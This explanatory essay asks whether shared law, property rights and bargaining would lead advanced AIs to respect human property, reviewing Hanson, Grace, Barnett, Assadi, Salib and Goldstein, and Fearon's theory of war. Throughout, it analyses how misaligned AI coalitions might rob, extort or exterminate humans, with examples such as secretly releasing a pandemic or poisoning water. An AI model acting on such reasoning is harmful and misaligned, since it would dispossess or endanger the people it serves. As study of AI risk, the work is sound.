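# Will law, property rights and markets bind advanced AI systems?

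## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

Most work on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) tries to give AI systems the values people want them to have. A smaller group of writers puts more weight on law. They argue that AIs could live peacefully with people even if their aims were quite different, because the AIs would have their own reasons to follow a shared system of property, contract and trade.

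Daniel Filan described such a world to his guest in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of his podcast on AI safety. In it, AIs work alongside people for a few decades, better at some tasks and worse at others, and so enter the ordinary system of wages and ownership. By about 2100, they do basically all the work. People own land and companies, live on the income and buy what the AIs make, but they do not own the AIs. Assadi compared this to the end of slavery, when former slave owners lost their slaves but could still own other things.

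Suppose one person in that world owns a house, a field and shares in a chip maker. Nobody wants to buy her labour any more, and she could not stop the AIs from taking the house. Why would they let her keep it, or the shares?

### The argument in steps

As premises and a conclusion, the answer runs roughly like this:

1. Many AIs exist, and no one of them can take control of the world alone.
2. These AIs have goals that owning property helps them to reach.
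3. They rely on law, above all the law of property and contract, to deal with one another.
4. Breaking that law against humans would cost them more than they would gain.
5. So they respect human property.

Defenders of the argument differ mostly over why the fourth premise should hold. Matthew Barnett compares the cost of fighting with the cost of trading. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that violence would destroy future trade, and Assadi argues that robbing anyone damages everyone's confidence in ownership. The main published rebuttal is *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an undated page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They object to several of the argument's steps.

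The first premise rules out a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one agent or coalition to take control of the world against all resistance. Even the richest company in a country lacks such power, since it can outspend anyone in court but must still let in police who have a warrant. Barnett (2024), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, thinks it more likely than not that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He compares AIs to genetically engineered humans, who might become more intelligent than everyone else but would, he expects, still mostly work within existing institutions. His prediction therefore does not depend on AIs staying less intelligent than people.

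In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi concedes more. He thinks AIs might refrain from robbing people even when robbery would be easy. On his account, the argument can hold even if AIs are collectively far stronger than humanity, as long as there are many of them and they have to worry about each other. He accepts that it fails for a single AI with nobody left to deal with, because an agent that can kill everyone unaided has no practical reason not to steal everything. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that one AI will end up in that position, though they call it a hard call. They add that several AIs might agree to become one agent, by building a successor that represents their combined goals or even by fusing their minds.

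A lone winner is more likely if takeoff is fast, meaning that AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A town can absorb a supermarket chain that arrives over twenty years, because other shops adapt, the council writes rules, and the chain signs leases that it wants the courts to uphold. There would be no time for any of this if the chain replaced every shop in a weekend. The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is a feedback loop in which AIs improve the software that makes AIs. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Improvement accelerates explosively if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

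Assadi thinks the historical estimates, which he calls extremely noisy, give about an even chance that *r* has recently been above 1 in AI. But he puts the chance of an actual explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent, because the supply of chips would be fixed while it lasted and the AIs would have to produce all their own training data. This lower figure is his personal judgement, not an output of the model. It matters a good deal because he also says that the usefulness of his proposal depends on takeoff speed.

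The second premise concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI system with goals that its makers and other people do not share. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, stress that such a system need not be conscious, evil or hateful. In a mild human case, a builder wants his fee, a homeowner wants a renovated kitchen, and a contract serves both without either coming to share the other's goal. The stock example in AI debates is a machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Barnett and Assadi both point out that such a machine could earn money and buy them.

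The argument does not cover every goal an AI might have. Barnett excludes an AI that values theft for its own sake, and Assadi excludes one with the objectives of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. Barnett thinks such agents are a small subset of all possible agents. That may be true, but it is little evidence of which goals real AI systems will acquire in training.

The premise also leaves out less advanced AIs. Salib and Goldstein mean systems that pursue goals through long-term plans, reason strategically about how people will respond, and have at least moderate power to act in the world. Assadi would give property rights to AIs whose desires persist from one situation to the next. He told Filan that it did not really make sense to give such rights to Claude Opus 4.5, his example of a then-current AI.

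Property rights, the subject of the third premise, are enforceable claims to hold, use and sell a thing and to exclude others from it. Assadi gave Filan two examples of what they do. Someone who owns a house can go home to sleep in it, and without ownership would have to look for an empty one each evening. A restaurant owner who keeps the profit has a reason to clean the floors. Neither example depends on human psychology, and one can imagine similar examples for AIs. A system that has paid for a month of computing power, for instance, needs to know that nobody else will be using it tomorrow.

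Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would deal with each other the way people do, though they don't deny that AIs would need some way to do so. AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or two AIs might jointly build a third that both trust. People could not take part in either arrangement.

The fourth premise concerns expropriation, which means taking property from its owners by force or decree without fair payment. A city expropriates the restaurant if it seizes it and pays nothing, but not if it buys it at the market price to widen a road. Assadi's large-scale example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and would easily win a war against Alaska. They leave Alaska alone, and Assadi thinks AIs would leave people alone for much the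 same reason.

Two objections apply to the fourth premise. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. If AIs came to see human property that way, an AI could rob people without losing the trust of other AIs, and the deterrent in the premise would vanish. Replying to Barnett (2024) in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that an AI might expect to double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught, and judge the gamble worth taking. The premise therefore requires that AIs value the law, that they count humans as owners, and that somebody detect the crime.

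The conclusion covers only what people own, not how much influence they have. The woman with the house and the chip shares could keep both for life while the AIs around her grew so rich that her fraction of the world's wealth became negligible.

### Prediction or proposal, worker or rentier

Proponents often make different arguments that look alike. Some predict that AIs will respect human property, while others propose that humans give AIs rights *so that* they will. AI rights here means only the private-law rights to own property, make contracts and sue, held by an AI in its own name. Salib and Goldstein note that corporations, which are not human either, already have these rights, and they think political rights for AIs are probably unnecessary. The case for AI rights here rests on human safety. Barnett also sees merit in the idea that AIs deserve rights because they could suffer, but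 he treats it as a separate argument.

Every proposal of this kind includes a prediction that AIs with rights would behave better than AIs without them, but someone can make the prediction without making the proposal. AIs might come to depend on property law in some other way, such as by working through companies that people own, and the prediction could then come true without any legislature acting. Evidence that AIs keep their contracts today, when they have no rights, would also support the prediction, but it would not show whether rights improve their behavior.

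The versions also differ over what humans still bring to the economy. In some, people have labour to sell, so an AI that harmed them would lose useful trading partners. In others, people are rentiers, who live on income from property rather than work, like the woman in the house. It is harder to explain why AIs would protect rentiers, because they would lose no workers by getting rid of them.

| | Humans still have labour to sell | Humans are pure rentiers |
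|---|---|---|
| **Prediction:** AIs will respect human property | Hanson on the early period; Barnett, April 2024 | Hanson on the later period; Barnett, April 2024 |
| **Proposal:** give AIs rights so that they do | Salib and Goldstein; Barnett, December 2024 | Assadi |

The economist Robin Hanson appears in both columns because he wrote about two periods, one when robots and people are productive partners and a later one when people have in effect retired. He forecast that people can prosper if robots keep the peace with them under the same law that the robots use among themselves. He therefore advised working harder on good law than on giving robots the right values.

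In April 2024 Barnett expected misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, win them, take jobs and trade with people "in exchange for our own property and services", which covers owners as well as workers. By December he was urging people to consider granting such rights if AIs demanded or required them. This proposal concerned the period before AIs greatly surpass humans, and he presented rights as a complement to AI control, which is research on stopping untrusted AIs from escaping or subverting safety measures.

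Salib and Goldstein's proposal assumes that humans will have something valuable to offer. They argue that human labour may stay worth buying for much longer than many expect. Assadi describes their scheme as one in which AIs want to hire people, for example to maintain data centres. This description fits their discussion of labour but is a little narrow, because in one of their own examples humans trade computing power for a cancer cure, and an owner could supply computing power without working.

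Assadi drops the assumption about labour and means his case for AI property rights to hold even if AIs want nothing that humans can do. He also thinks that rights would change the degree of misalignment, which Salib and Goldstein take as given. If an AI may keep its wages, he argues, a company can recover its training costs only by building an AI that wants to pay them back. His post first called AI property rights the best way to reduce the risk of a violent uprising, but he changed this to a good way after a reader objected that he had not compared the alternatives.

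### Where the argument came from

The line of descent is short, and most of it is recent.

- 2009: Hanson published "Prefer Law to Values", which Assadi cites at the end of his own post.
- April 2024: Barnett set out his prediction on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many participants regard AI as a threat to human survival.
- August 2024: Salib and Goldstein's draft reached the PhilPapers archive on the 1st. Two days later Barnett shared it on the forum and said that it matched many of his own thoughts.
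- December 2024: Barnett made the case for granting AIs legal freedoms, and cited the draft.
- January 2026: Assadi last edited his post, on the 3rd.
- 2026: The *Virginia Law Review* published Salib and Goldstein's article.

A comment thread between Barnett and Wei Dai, another regular in these debates, also partly inspired the paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies a bargaining model of war to humans and AIs. The paper is more pessimistic, concluding that failures of information and commitment are especially likely between the two.

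Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and Goldstein teaches philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. Both also have posts at the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a public statement. Assadi is Chief of Staff at Mechanize, where Barnett also works. The company sells training environments, the simulated tasks on which AI systems practise, to leading AI laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in continued AI development. Barnett wrote in April 2024 that his views make him less likely to support heavy regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, call in their book for a halt to the development of superhuman AI.

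## Why might shared law matter more than shared values?

Robin Hanson wrote "Prefer Law to Values" in October 2009, after discussing robots with two groups. He asked the undergraduates in his law and economics class what sort of robots they would want in future, and most wanted weak ones that people could easily kill. He then attended a workshop after the Singularity Summit, a conference on machines more intelligent than people. The two dozen experts were mostly willing to accept very powerful robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the larger point, and he responded by posing a series of choices about where, and with whom, to live.

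### From immigrants to robots

Someone who has to leave her country and pick another would want people she already knows and likes, a market for her skills, cheap goods and little danger of theft or violence. She would not look for a place where people are short and sickly, and Hanson doubts that she would consult an international survey of values. This example supports the modest premise that whether strangers trade with her and leave her in peace affects her life more than what they care about.

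Hanson then asks which immigrants a country should want, and answers that it should want able, law-abiding ones, because able people make better trading partners. This assumes that other people's abilities benefit us as long as they obey the law, which counts against the students' preference for robots too weak to be much use. Hanson allows some exceptions. In a democracy, immigrants might vote to overturn the laws that help natives prosper, and very unhappy immigrants might revolt. Tastes also matter a little, because people who like the same hiking trails crowd them, while people who like the same food lead shops to stock more of it. He expects peace and productivity to outweigh these concerns. The exceptions could be larger with AIs, because software can copy itself and a minority could quickly become a majority. Denying AIs the vote would stop them from overturning the law through elections,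 but it wouldn't prevent a revolt.

The immigrant comparison applies to robots in what Hanson calls the early to intermediate era, when they are not vastly more capable than people. During that era, humans and robots need a law that both accept as a good enough way to settle disputes. He argues that people need not care much what robots want if robots get it mainly through trade.

Hanson also says that people praise wild animals but don't actually like them much, because wild animals do not keep the peace and are hard to do business with. He meant this as evidence that people prize lawfulness. It also fairly describes how a stronger party treats creatures that cannot take part in its legal order, and humans might be such creatures to a sufficiently advanced AI.

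For the later era, when robots far outclass people, Hanson changes the comparison to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she no longer cares whether the locals value them. She still wants friends, low prices and safety from predation. The premise is that someone with savings and no useful labour can live well among more productive strangers. Hanson forecasts that human "retirement income" would buy a comfortable, if not central, place in the robots' world.

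That forecast depends on robots using the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans. If disputes between robots had their own courts, closing the courts that handle disputes with people would not stop robots from enforcing contracts against each other. Under a single system, robots could not remove humans' protection without affecting rules they rely on themselves. Hanson's post states this condition but does not explain why powerful robots would keep meeting it.

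### What exactly is there to fear from other values?

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that even a neutral AI could be dangerous. If a very powerful system valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, he wrote, humans could not expect to survive in the long run. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that Chalmers had given no reasons to fear robots beyond the standard reasons to fear foreigners, which Hanson listed and answered one by one.

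- **Strangers.** Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so killing an unexpected stranger on sight was probably wise. Hanson thinks this explains the fear of robots without justifying it. Trade, contract, law and treaties now keep the peace between people who differ greatly. They require each side to know what behaviour to expect and to speak a language the other can translate, but not to share values.
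- **Richer rivals.** Cars made people who loved working with horses relatively poorer, and the horses did far worse. Much of what people want depends on their absolute wealth, so they can fall behind without going short, but some goods, such as houses with a sea view, are scarce. Hanson points out that similar values make this problem worse. Someone who wants a sea view should hope that the new rich prefer mountains.
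- **War and theft.** Hanson accepts that these still happen and that their decline over recent centuries may not continue. But he credits the decline to better ways of making commitments and monitoring important acts, and hardly at all to sympathy between distant peoples.

Hanson also answers people who worry that richer rivals will threaten their descendants' survival, and not just their access to luxuries such as sea views. He argues that because interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence, modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights remain secure. The arithmetic is sound, but he assumes that property will be secure. His answer to the fear of poverty is therefore only as good as his answer to the fear of theft, which relies on a historical trend among humans, none of whom was vastly more capable than the rest.

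After readers misunderstood him, he added a note saying that robots' values do make some difference and that people do have things to fear. He complained that an obsession with values distracts from better priorities. He recommended mixing humans and robots so that many natural alliances include both, and using the same or similar institutions among humans, among robots, and between the two.

### Law against an AI that wants what you want

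In one of her two replies to Hanson, Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, says that law does not in principle beat shared values. You would be far better off if everyone in the world economy wanted to please you than if they merely traded with you. An AI that wanted its owner to flourish would look for ways to help that aren't in any contract.

She nevertheless agrees that law should get more of the attention, because people can check whether an AI obeys it. A weak chess player can guess that a grandmaster will win but not which moves the grandmaster will make. Similarly, people who know what a superhuman AI is trying to achieve still can't foresee how it will go about it, which makes it hard to infer the AI's values from its conduct. To tell whether it did something alarming for the general good or for its own benefit, observers would have to redo all its calculations and trust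 its information. They could establish much more easily whether it broke a simple rule.

Grace gives the example of a firm that people pay to make cheap red paint. They later discover that it has polluted the water, which nobody paid it to protect, and respond with laws. She says it is hard enough to find out whether the firm gives its staff proper toilet breaks, and nobody could work out whether its policy on breaks is close to the best one by some agreed set of values.

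Grace also objects to saying that "we" will give AIs good values. Most people will have no part in building the AI and will have to trust whoever did, so a rule they can verify is worth more to them than a developer's assurance. This seems right as far as it goes, but it only concerns which kind of control is easier to inspect, and a clever enough AI might hide its crimes as well as its motives. She thinks values are probably the thing to work on if one AI will quickly come to control everything, but prefers law if AI improves gradually and no single agent outgrows human society for a long time.

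### Why would the strong uphold a law that protects the weak?

Grace begins her other reply by saying she had assumed that law would protect people while AIs were about as capable as humans, but not once AIs were far more powerful. An AI able to take a person's property would seem to gain by doing so whenever the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded what the person might produce with it. Once machines are cheap and productive, that could be true of nearly everyone.

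She changed her mind, somewhat, because this calculation imagines one powerful AI facing one person. With many powerful agents it goes differently:

1. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms, and everybody bears the cost of the fighting.
2. Law is a way out. A very large group commits in advance to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others.
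3. Anyone who wants to abandon that commitment has to bring a majority along at the same moment. Each potential recruit may report the plot, and has good reason to, since the enforcers may punish those who merely kept quiet.
4. Even a successful raid leaves the raiders in a smaller group that now has a precedent for robbing minorities. Many of them should expect a real chance of being in the next minority.

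None of these steps requires kindness or any strength on the victims' part. Humans could be powerless and still safe if enough powerful AIs wanted to keep the group's commitment intact. Assadi later based his argument on the same fear.

A rough calculation shows how strong the fear in the last step would need to be. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs own 99 per cent of the world's wealth and humans own 1 per cent. Each AI holds 9.9 per cent and would hold 10 per cent after robbing the humans. The robbery is a mistake if it raises an AI's chance of losing everything in a later raid from zero to more than 1 per cent. If humans owned half of everything, that threshold would be 50 per cent, so by this calculation humans are safer when they own a smaller share.

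This calculation overstates the deterrent, though, because an AI could also gain from later raids. If it is as likely to join the next raid as to be its victim, its gains and losses cancel out on average, except for what the fighting destroys and the investments AIs forgo for fear of being raided. So the deterrent depends on these losses being large, or on AIs disliking risk. It would be weak among AIs that could rob each other with little effort and no violence.

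The step about informers is also open to question. If AIs could inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, a plotter could approach only recruits who would keep the secret, which would make recruiting a majority much less dangerous. Enforcers could use the same technique to find plotters, so it could make the law either more or less stable. The number of independent agents also matters. Grace notes that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined would organise a takeover more easily than millions would. A million copies of one system with one goal might resemble the three agents more than the millions.

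Grace herself identifies what may be the argument's most serious weakness. A focal point is a rule that many agents follow because each expects the others to follow it, and a sharp social boundary can supply one. If everyone can see the boundary between humans and AIs, AIs might all expect one another to side against humans, without any plotting that enforcers could punish. If no other boundary were as clear, the precedent would not make AIs fear being targeted next, because stopping at humans might look natural.

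Her remedy resembles Hanson's. She would avoid separate laws for humans and robots, encourage trade and friendship between them, and welcome a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures to blur the distinction. She thinks the legal part is feasible if people arrange it from the start. Blurring the distinction looks harder, since ordinary humans would still stand out for their biology and their much lower abilities.

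Present-day evidence for the mechanism is hard to interpret. Societies do not loot their old people, but Grace points out that the reason could be compassion rather than law. She suggests looking at groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities, some foreigners and the dead. Her impression is that these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, even though others do take from them by force or under the guise of justice. She says she has not studied this extensively.

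### How Hanson's position has changed

In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), Hanson treats conflict with superintelligent machines as one more conflict between generations. People save in midlife and depend in old age on younger strangers to honour the promises their savings bought, and in rich countries the young usually do. Hanson recommends strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, because he thinks our descendants would hesitate to break a deeply entrenched practice for fear of disrupting the larger order that depends on it. He concedes that today's law enforces few of the terms that dead people try to impose on the living, which is awkward for his argument because the dead are the one older generation with no power at all.

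In *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that the analogy fails because of the difference in power. Humans may have too little to offer in payment, and AIs may have little incentive to respect the existing human legal system. Both depend on the AIs' values, so in his view it is crucial even under Hanson's approach to get those values into the right range. He added that even similar values might not be enough, given how invading societies have treated indigenous ones.

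In March 2023, in *AI risk, again*, Hanson put more weight on competition. Managers and political leaders already benefit themselves at the expense of owners, customers and citizens, and competition between organisations keeps the loss tolerable. He thinks humans could tolerate a loss two or four times as large from ventures that AIs run. A venture would occasionally suffer the equivalent of a coup, but people as a whole would do fine if each venture were a small part of the world economy. This assumes that the coups happen separately, but ventures that all ran on the same AI model might have them at about the same time.

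A month later, in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay, he considered a revolution in which a coalition of AIs seizes human assets and most people die. He calls this possible, with or without AI, and observes that working adults today could try to kill all the retirees and take their property. He argues that they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and worry that a first revolution would make later ones easier, with themselves as possible targets. That worry is close to Grace's point about precedent.

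The essay also differs from the 2009 argument in other ways. Hanson now says that AIs will think and act roughly like humans, because they will have to fit into social roles that humans shaped. In 2009 he had asked only that robots keep the law. He also warns against enslaving AIs that might resent it. He thinks freeing them would cost little, because AIs would be easy to copy, so their wages would stay near subsistence and owning one would be worth little.

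Hanson also divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or what AIs need (hardware, energy, patents, land), and everyone else. Almost everybody today is in the last group. If AIs suddenly took most jobs, these people would have no retirement income for any law to protect, and without enough charity most humans might starve. Hanson suggests insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AIs and the assets they need if such a sudden job loss happened.

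His more recent post *AI is Acceleration* is gloomier. He writes that descendants have always changed their values and eventually beaten their living ancestors in most conflicts, and that by default AI descendants will do the same. Ancestors could prevent this only by acquiring "unprecedented powers" over them. He doesn't withdraw the argument about law, and ancestors could lose most conflicts and still keep their homes. But the post doesn't repeat his promise of a comfortable retirement.

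### Carlsmith's verdict

In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, part of a series of essays on otherness and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) takes up Hanson's wider complaint that people who worry about AI are "othering" it. He grants the complaint some force, because worry about AI really is fear of an uncontrolled other, and such fears have a bad history. He also thinks Hanson makes an important point when he says that human values would drift a long way even without AI. Anyone who wants to control the values of AIs for the sake of the future then has a similar reason to control the values of future people, a prospect Carlsmith finds uncomfortable.

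Carlsmith rejects Hanson's reasons for not worrying about violence. Some differences do justify fear, such as a neighbour's willingness to murder, and training AIs to fit into the human economy need not give them values like ours. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives will still protect humans when AIs hold most of the hard power.

Carlsmith says he will not go into this last point in depth, and he does not work through the argument about sequel revolutions. A reader commenting on the essay thought he had missed Hanson's point that AIs may never form a single side. The reader wrote that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a group and have no common cause. Another reader replied that the result could look much the same to humans unless many of the AIs are reliably on our side. Both may be right,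 because AIs that cared nothing for people could ruin them by fighting each other, without ever uniting against them.

In a later essay, which *The technology of liberalism* quotes, Carlsmith asks what makes a boundary bind, and finds only two answers in Yudkowsky's picture of the future, hard power and ethics. The fear of what happens once the law breaks down, which Hanson and Grace point to, is also a form of hard power, because an AI would be afraid of other AIs.

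Hanson's comparisons to the immigrant and the retiree rely on outside enforcement, which he leaves in the background. An immigrant who robs his landlord faces police who work for neither of them. A government that seized the homes of foreign pensioners could face its own courts, the pensioners' home governments and, in an extreme case, an army. Neither the newcomers nor their hosts control all of these alone, which is a large part of why neither needs to ask what the other values. If AIs came to do the policing, judging and fighting, humans would have no one else to protect them, and they would keep their property only if enough AIs had reasons to defend it against the rest.

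## Why would an AI that could win a conflict prefer to trade?

Barnett thinks that even if no police force or army could stop a group of AIs from robbing people, the AIs might still leave people alone, because robbery on that scale means war, and they could lose more in a war than they gained. His outline for a post against the idea of a decisive strategic advantage compares two options. An AI can try to take over the world and steal everyone's property, or it can get very rich within a system of compromise, trade and law. The choice depends both on whether the AI could win a war and on how much better off winning would leave it.

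### Taking everything or growing rich

Barnett gives two main reasons for an AI not to fight. Fighting uses up resources that the AI could have put to work, and it may fail, which would be a disaster for an AI that would otherwise have become rich. Like Grace, Barnett adds that every ally the AI recruits might expose the plot. A very able AI could also earn very high wages, so the lawful option becomes more attractive as the AI's chances of winning rise.

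Suppose a group of AIs expects to own 40 per cent of the world if it keeps to the law. It has a 90 per cent chance of winning everything in a war, but would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the world by fighting, whatever the outcome. War is then worth 80 per cent of the world to the group on average, twice what it would own by keeping to the law. But if the group expected to own 85 per cent under the law, the same war would leave it poorer on average.

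This is why Barnett says human weakness "cuts both ways". A powerful AI could defeat everyone, but it would gain little by defeating people who do not threaten its power. He compares humans in that future to hunter-gatherers today, who almost never get in the way of anyone's goals. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who strongly disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them that doesn't exist now.

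The comparison deals with only one motive for harming people, which is to remove a threat. Someone who has no quarrel with hunter-gatherers may still want their land. How fast the cost of an attack falls also matters. Humans who own 1 per cent of the world are not worth robbing if the robbery costs 2 per cent, but they are if it costs a thousandth of 1 per cent. Barnett says that war is inefficient even against weak opponents, which is probably true of most wars so far, but he doesn't show that the cost would stay above the gain. Carlsmith points out that when a takeover is almost free, even a trivial goal can justify it. He cites Nick Bostrom's example of an AI told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to check and recheck that it has made one.

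A similar point, made in a reply to Barnett's outline, is that an AI that could surround the sun with solar collectors might consider the damage from a war on Earth negligible compared with what it could gain, even if rebuilding took it fifty years.

Barnett also argues that an AI that attacked humans in the near future would face severe retaliation, because humans still control the physical world. In the distant future humans would be easier to harm, but they would matter so little that harming them would hardly be worthwhile. On this reasoning the most dangerous time lies in between, when people can no longer defend themselves but still own a large part of the world. The AIs that expect only 40 per cent are in this middle period. For them, Barnett has to argue instead that even a side that would gain by fighting can usually gain more by making a deal.

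### Fearon's theory of war

Barnett takes this argument from political science. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that because war destroys lives and resources, both sides would do better to agree on the same outcome beforehand than to fight, whoever wins. A country's expectation of winning is therefore not enough to explain why it fought. One also has to explain why the two sides could not find a deal, or could not trust one.

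In Fearon's illustration, two people must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of getting the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. These splits make up the bargaining range.

The same calculation works for AIs and humans. Let *p* be the AIs' chance of winning control of everything, and let *c* and *h* be the AIs' and humans' losses from fighting, as shares of everything. War is worth *p − c* to the AIs, so they will accept any deal that leaves humans at most 1 − *p* + *c*. War is worth 1 − *p* − *h* to humans, so they will accept any share at least that large. The most the AIs will leave humans is always greater than the least humans will accept, by *c* + *h*, so both sides will always prefer some deal to war.

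| AIs' chance of winning | Cost to each side | Least that humans would accept | Most that AIs would leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0% | 2% |

A deal is possible in both cases, but only the first would leave humans a large share. As the AIs' chance of winning approaches certainty and their losses from fighting approach zero, the most they would leave humans approaches zero.

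The last column also shows how much property humans can hold without tempting the AIs to threaten them. In the second case, humans who owned 2 per cent of the world could keep all of it, because the AIs would gain nothing on average by fighting for it, but humans who owned half the world could keep only 2 of their 50 percentage points. Barnett is right about weakness here, but it protects people who are already poor. Fearon similarly says that costs should be measured against what there is to win, so two countries with little to gain from beating each other face a high relative cost even if neither expects much damage.

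The result assumes, among other things, that neither side likes to gamble with everything at stake. Fearon doubts that many leaders have preferred an even chance of all or nothing to a guaranteed half, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. We can be less sure about AIs. An AI whose goal required most of the world's resources, and which had no use for less, might well choose the gamble.

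Another assumption is that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. Fearon replies that money or lotteries can usually create a compromise, as when Mafia families avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. A lottery, for example, fails if the loser can refuse to hand over the prize.

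Barnett lists three circumstances in which rational parties go to war: uncertainty about the opponent's capabilities, commitment problems and indivisible goods. He sees no good reason to expect any of them between humans and advanced AIs. Indivisible goods seem the least worrying, since AIs and humans could divide most of what they both want. The other two are harder to dismiss. But even if Barnett were right about all three, his critics would still ask what kind of peace his theory predicts.

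### How much would the AIs leave?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted, for the sake of argument, that an AI able to wipe out humanity would rather negotiate. He argued that it would pay humans no more than it would cost to exterminate them, because nobody has a selfish reason to accept less from a deal than they could get without one. Barnett had suggested that people might still be well off with a tiny share of all resources, such as 0.01 per cent, though the critic does not claim that this is Barnett's central estimate.

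The critic expects that exterminating humans would take too little effort to deter an AI from doing it. Spreading dangerous germs, poisoning the water or destroying the harvests would take far fewer resources than people need to live on. Humans could try to deter the AI by threatening to destroy things it wants. But the critic doubts that even all the world's nuclear weapons would be enough if the AI were too widely distributed for anyone to switch off.

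People need much more than 0.01 per cent of today's resources. The critic says that housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take over 5 per cent of the world's land. This is slightly too high, because 8.2 billion people at that density need about 6.3 million square kilometres, or 4.2 per cent of the world's 149 million. The figure passes 5 per cent only if one excludes uninhabitable land, such as ice and desert. The argument still holds, since 4.2 per cent is 420 times as much as 0.01 per cent. Most people would also need land elsewhere to grow their food, as agriculture now takes up about 34 per cent of all land.

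Growth could make a tiny share valuable, but it takes time. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before 0.01 per cent of it equalled everything the world produces today. At 30 per cent a year, which is far faster than any large economy has grown for long, this would take about 35 years, and people would need to eat in the meantime. The critic adds that an AI wanting to spread through space would value resources on Earth most at the beginning, because every early delay reduces what it can eventually reach. It would therefore be least willing to spare land and materials when people most needed them.

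Byrnes objects that such a bargain may be extortion. In his example, an AI would gain by secretly releasing a pandemic. By Fearon's logic, the AI and its potential victims could do better by negotiating, so the AI would offer to hold back in return for, say, a doubling of its wealth. Both sides would prefer this to a pandemic. But the AI may not be able to make the threat publicly, even if it could safely release the pandemic in secret. And if people did pay, the same AI or another could soon return and demand far more.

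Byrnes then extends the example to all AIs acting together. As the AIs stand to lose less from war and humans have less to offer, the bargain gets worse for humans. Eventually the AIs might take everything and offer humans only a painless death in return for not resisting. Even this deal would be better for both sides than war.

Barnett accepts that extortion could happen, but replies that it probably wouldn't leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He thinks people could still have a comfortable retirement, though he says he has not fully explained or defended this view. The reply works if growth outpaces the fall in the human share, but growth by itself does not stop AIs from demanding more. If AIs made the world a hundred times richer, a 2 per cent share would give humans twice what the whole world has now, while a 0.5 per cent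 share would give them half.

Byrnes's objection shows that Fearon's theory doesn't establish that AIs will respect human property. The theory predicts which divisions both sides will prefer to fighting, but not that either side will respect what the other already owns. A side that hands over 48 per cent of the world to avoid a war has still been expropriated. To argue that AIs would respect property as well as avoid war, Barnett needs some other reason why threatening war would be unprofitable, and he appeals to the many other AIs that would want the rule of law to continue.

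### Deals that nobody can bind themselves to keep

The argument so far assumes that the AIs' chance of winning stays fixed. If people expect it to rise, they may have a reason to fight now, even though there is a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting.

Suppose that the AIs have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 99 per cent chance from the next period onwards, where a period might be a few years. A war now would cost humans a tenth of the output of every period. Humans have a 40 per cent chance of winning everything, so fighting now is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 of a period's output to them in each period, or 3.0 over ten periods.

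If humans wait, the AIs can offer them at most the whole output of the first period, which is worth 1. After that the AIs are nearly certain to win and, with a fighting cost of 0.01, will leave humans no more than 2 per cent of each period's output. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.02 = 1.18 to humans over ten periods, which gives them a reason to strike first.

| Periods that humans care about | Fighting now | Waiting, at most |
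|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.18 |

Over two or three periods, waiting is better. From four periods on, the one good period no longer makes up for what follows it.

Both sides would prefer a deal in which humans received 35 per cent of output in every period. Over ten periods, humans would get 3.5 rather than 3.0, and the AIs would get 6.5 rather than the 5.0 they would get from a war in which they too lost a tenth of output. But the AIs cannot bind themselves to keep giving humans 35 per cent once they are strong enough to give only 2 per cent. Humans can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to them today.

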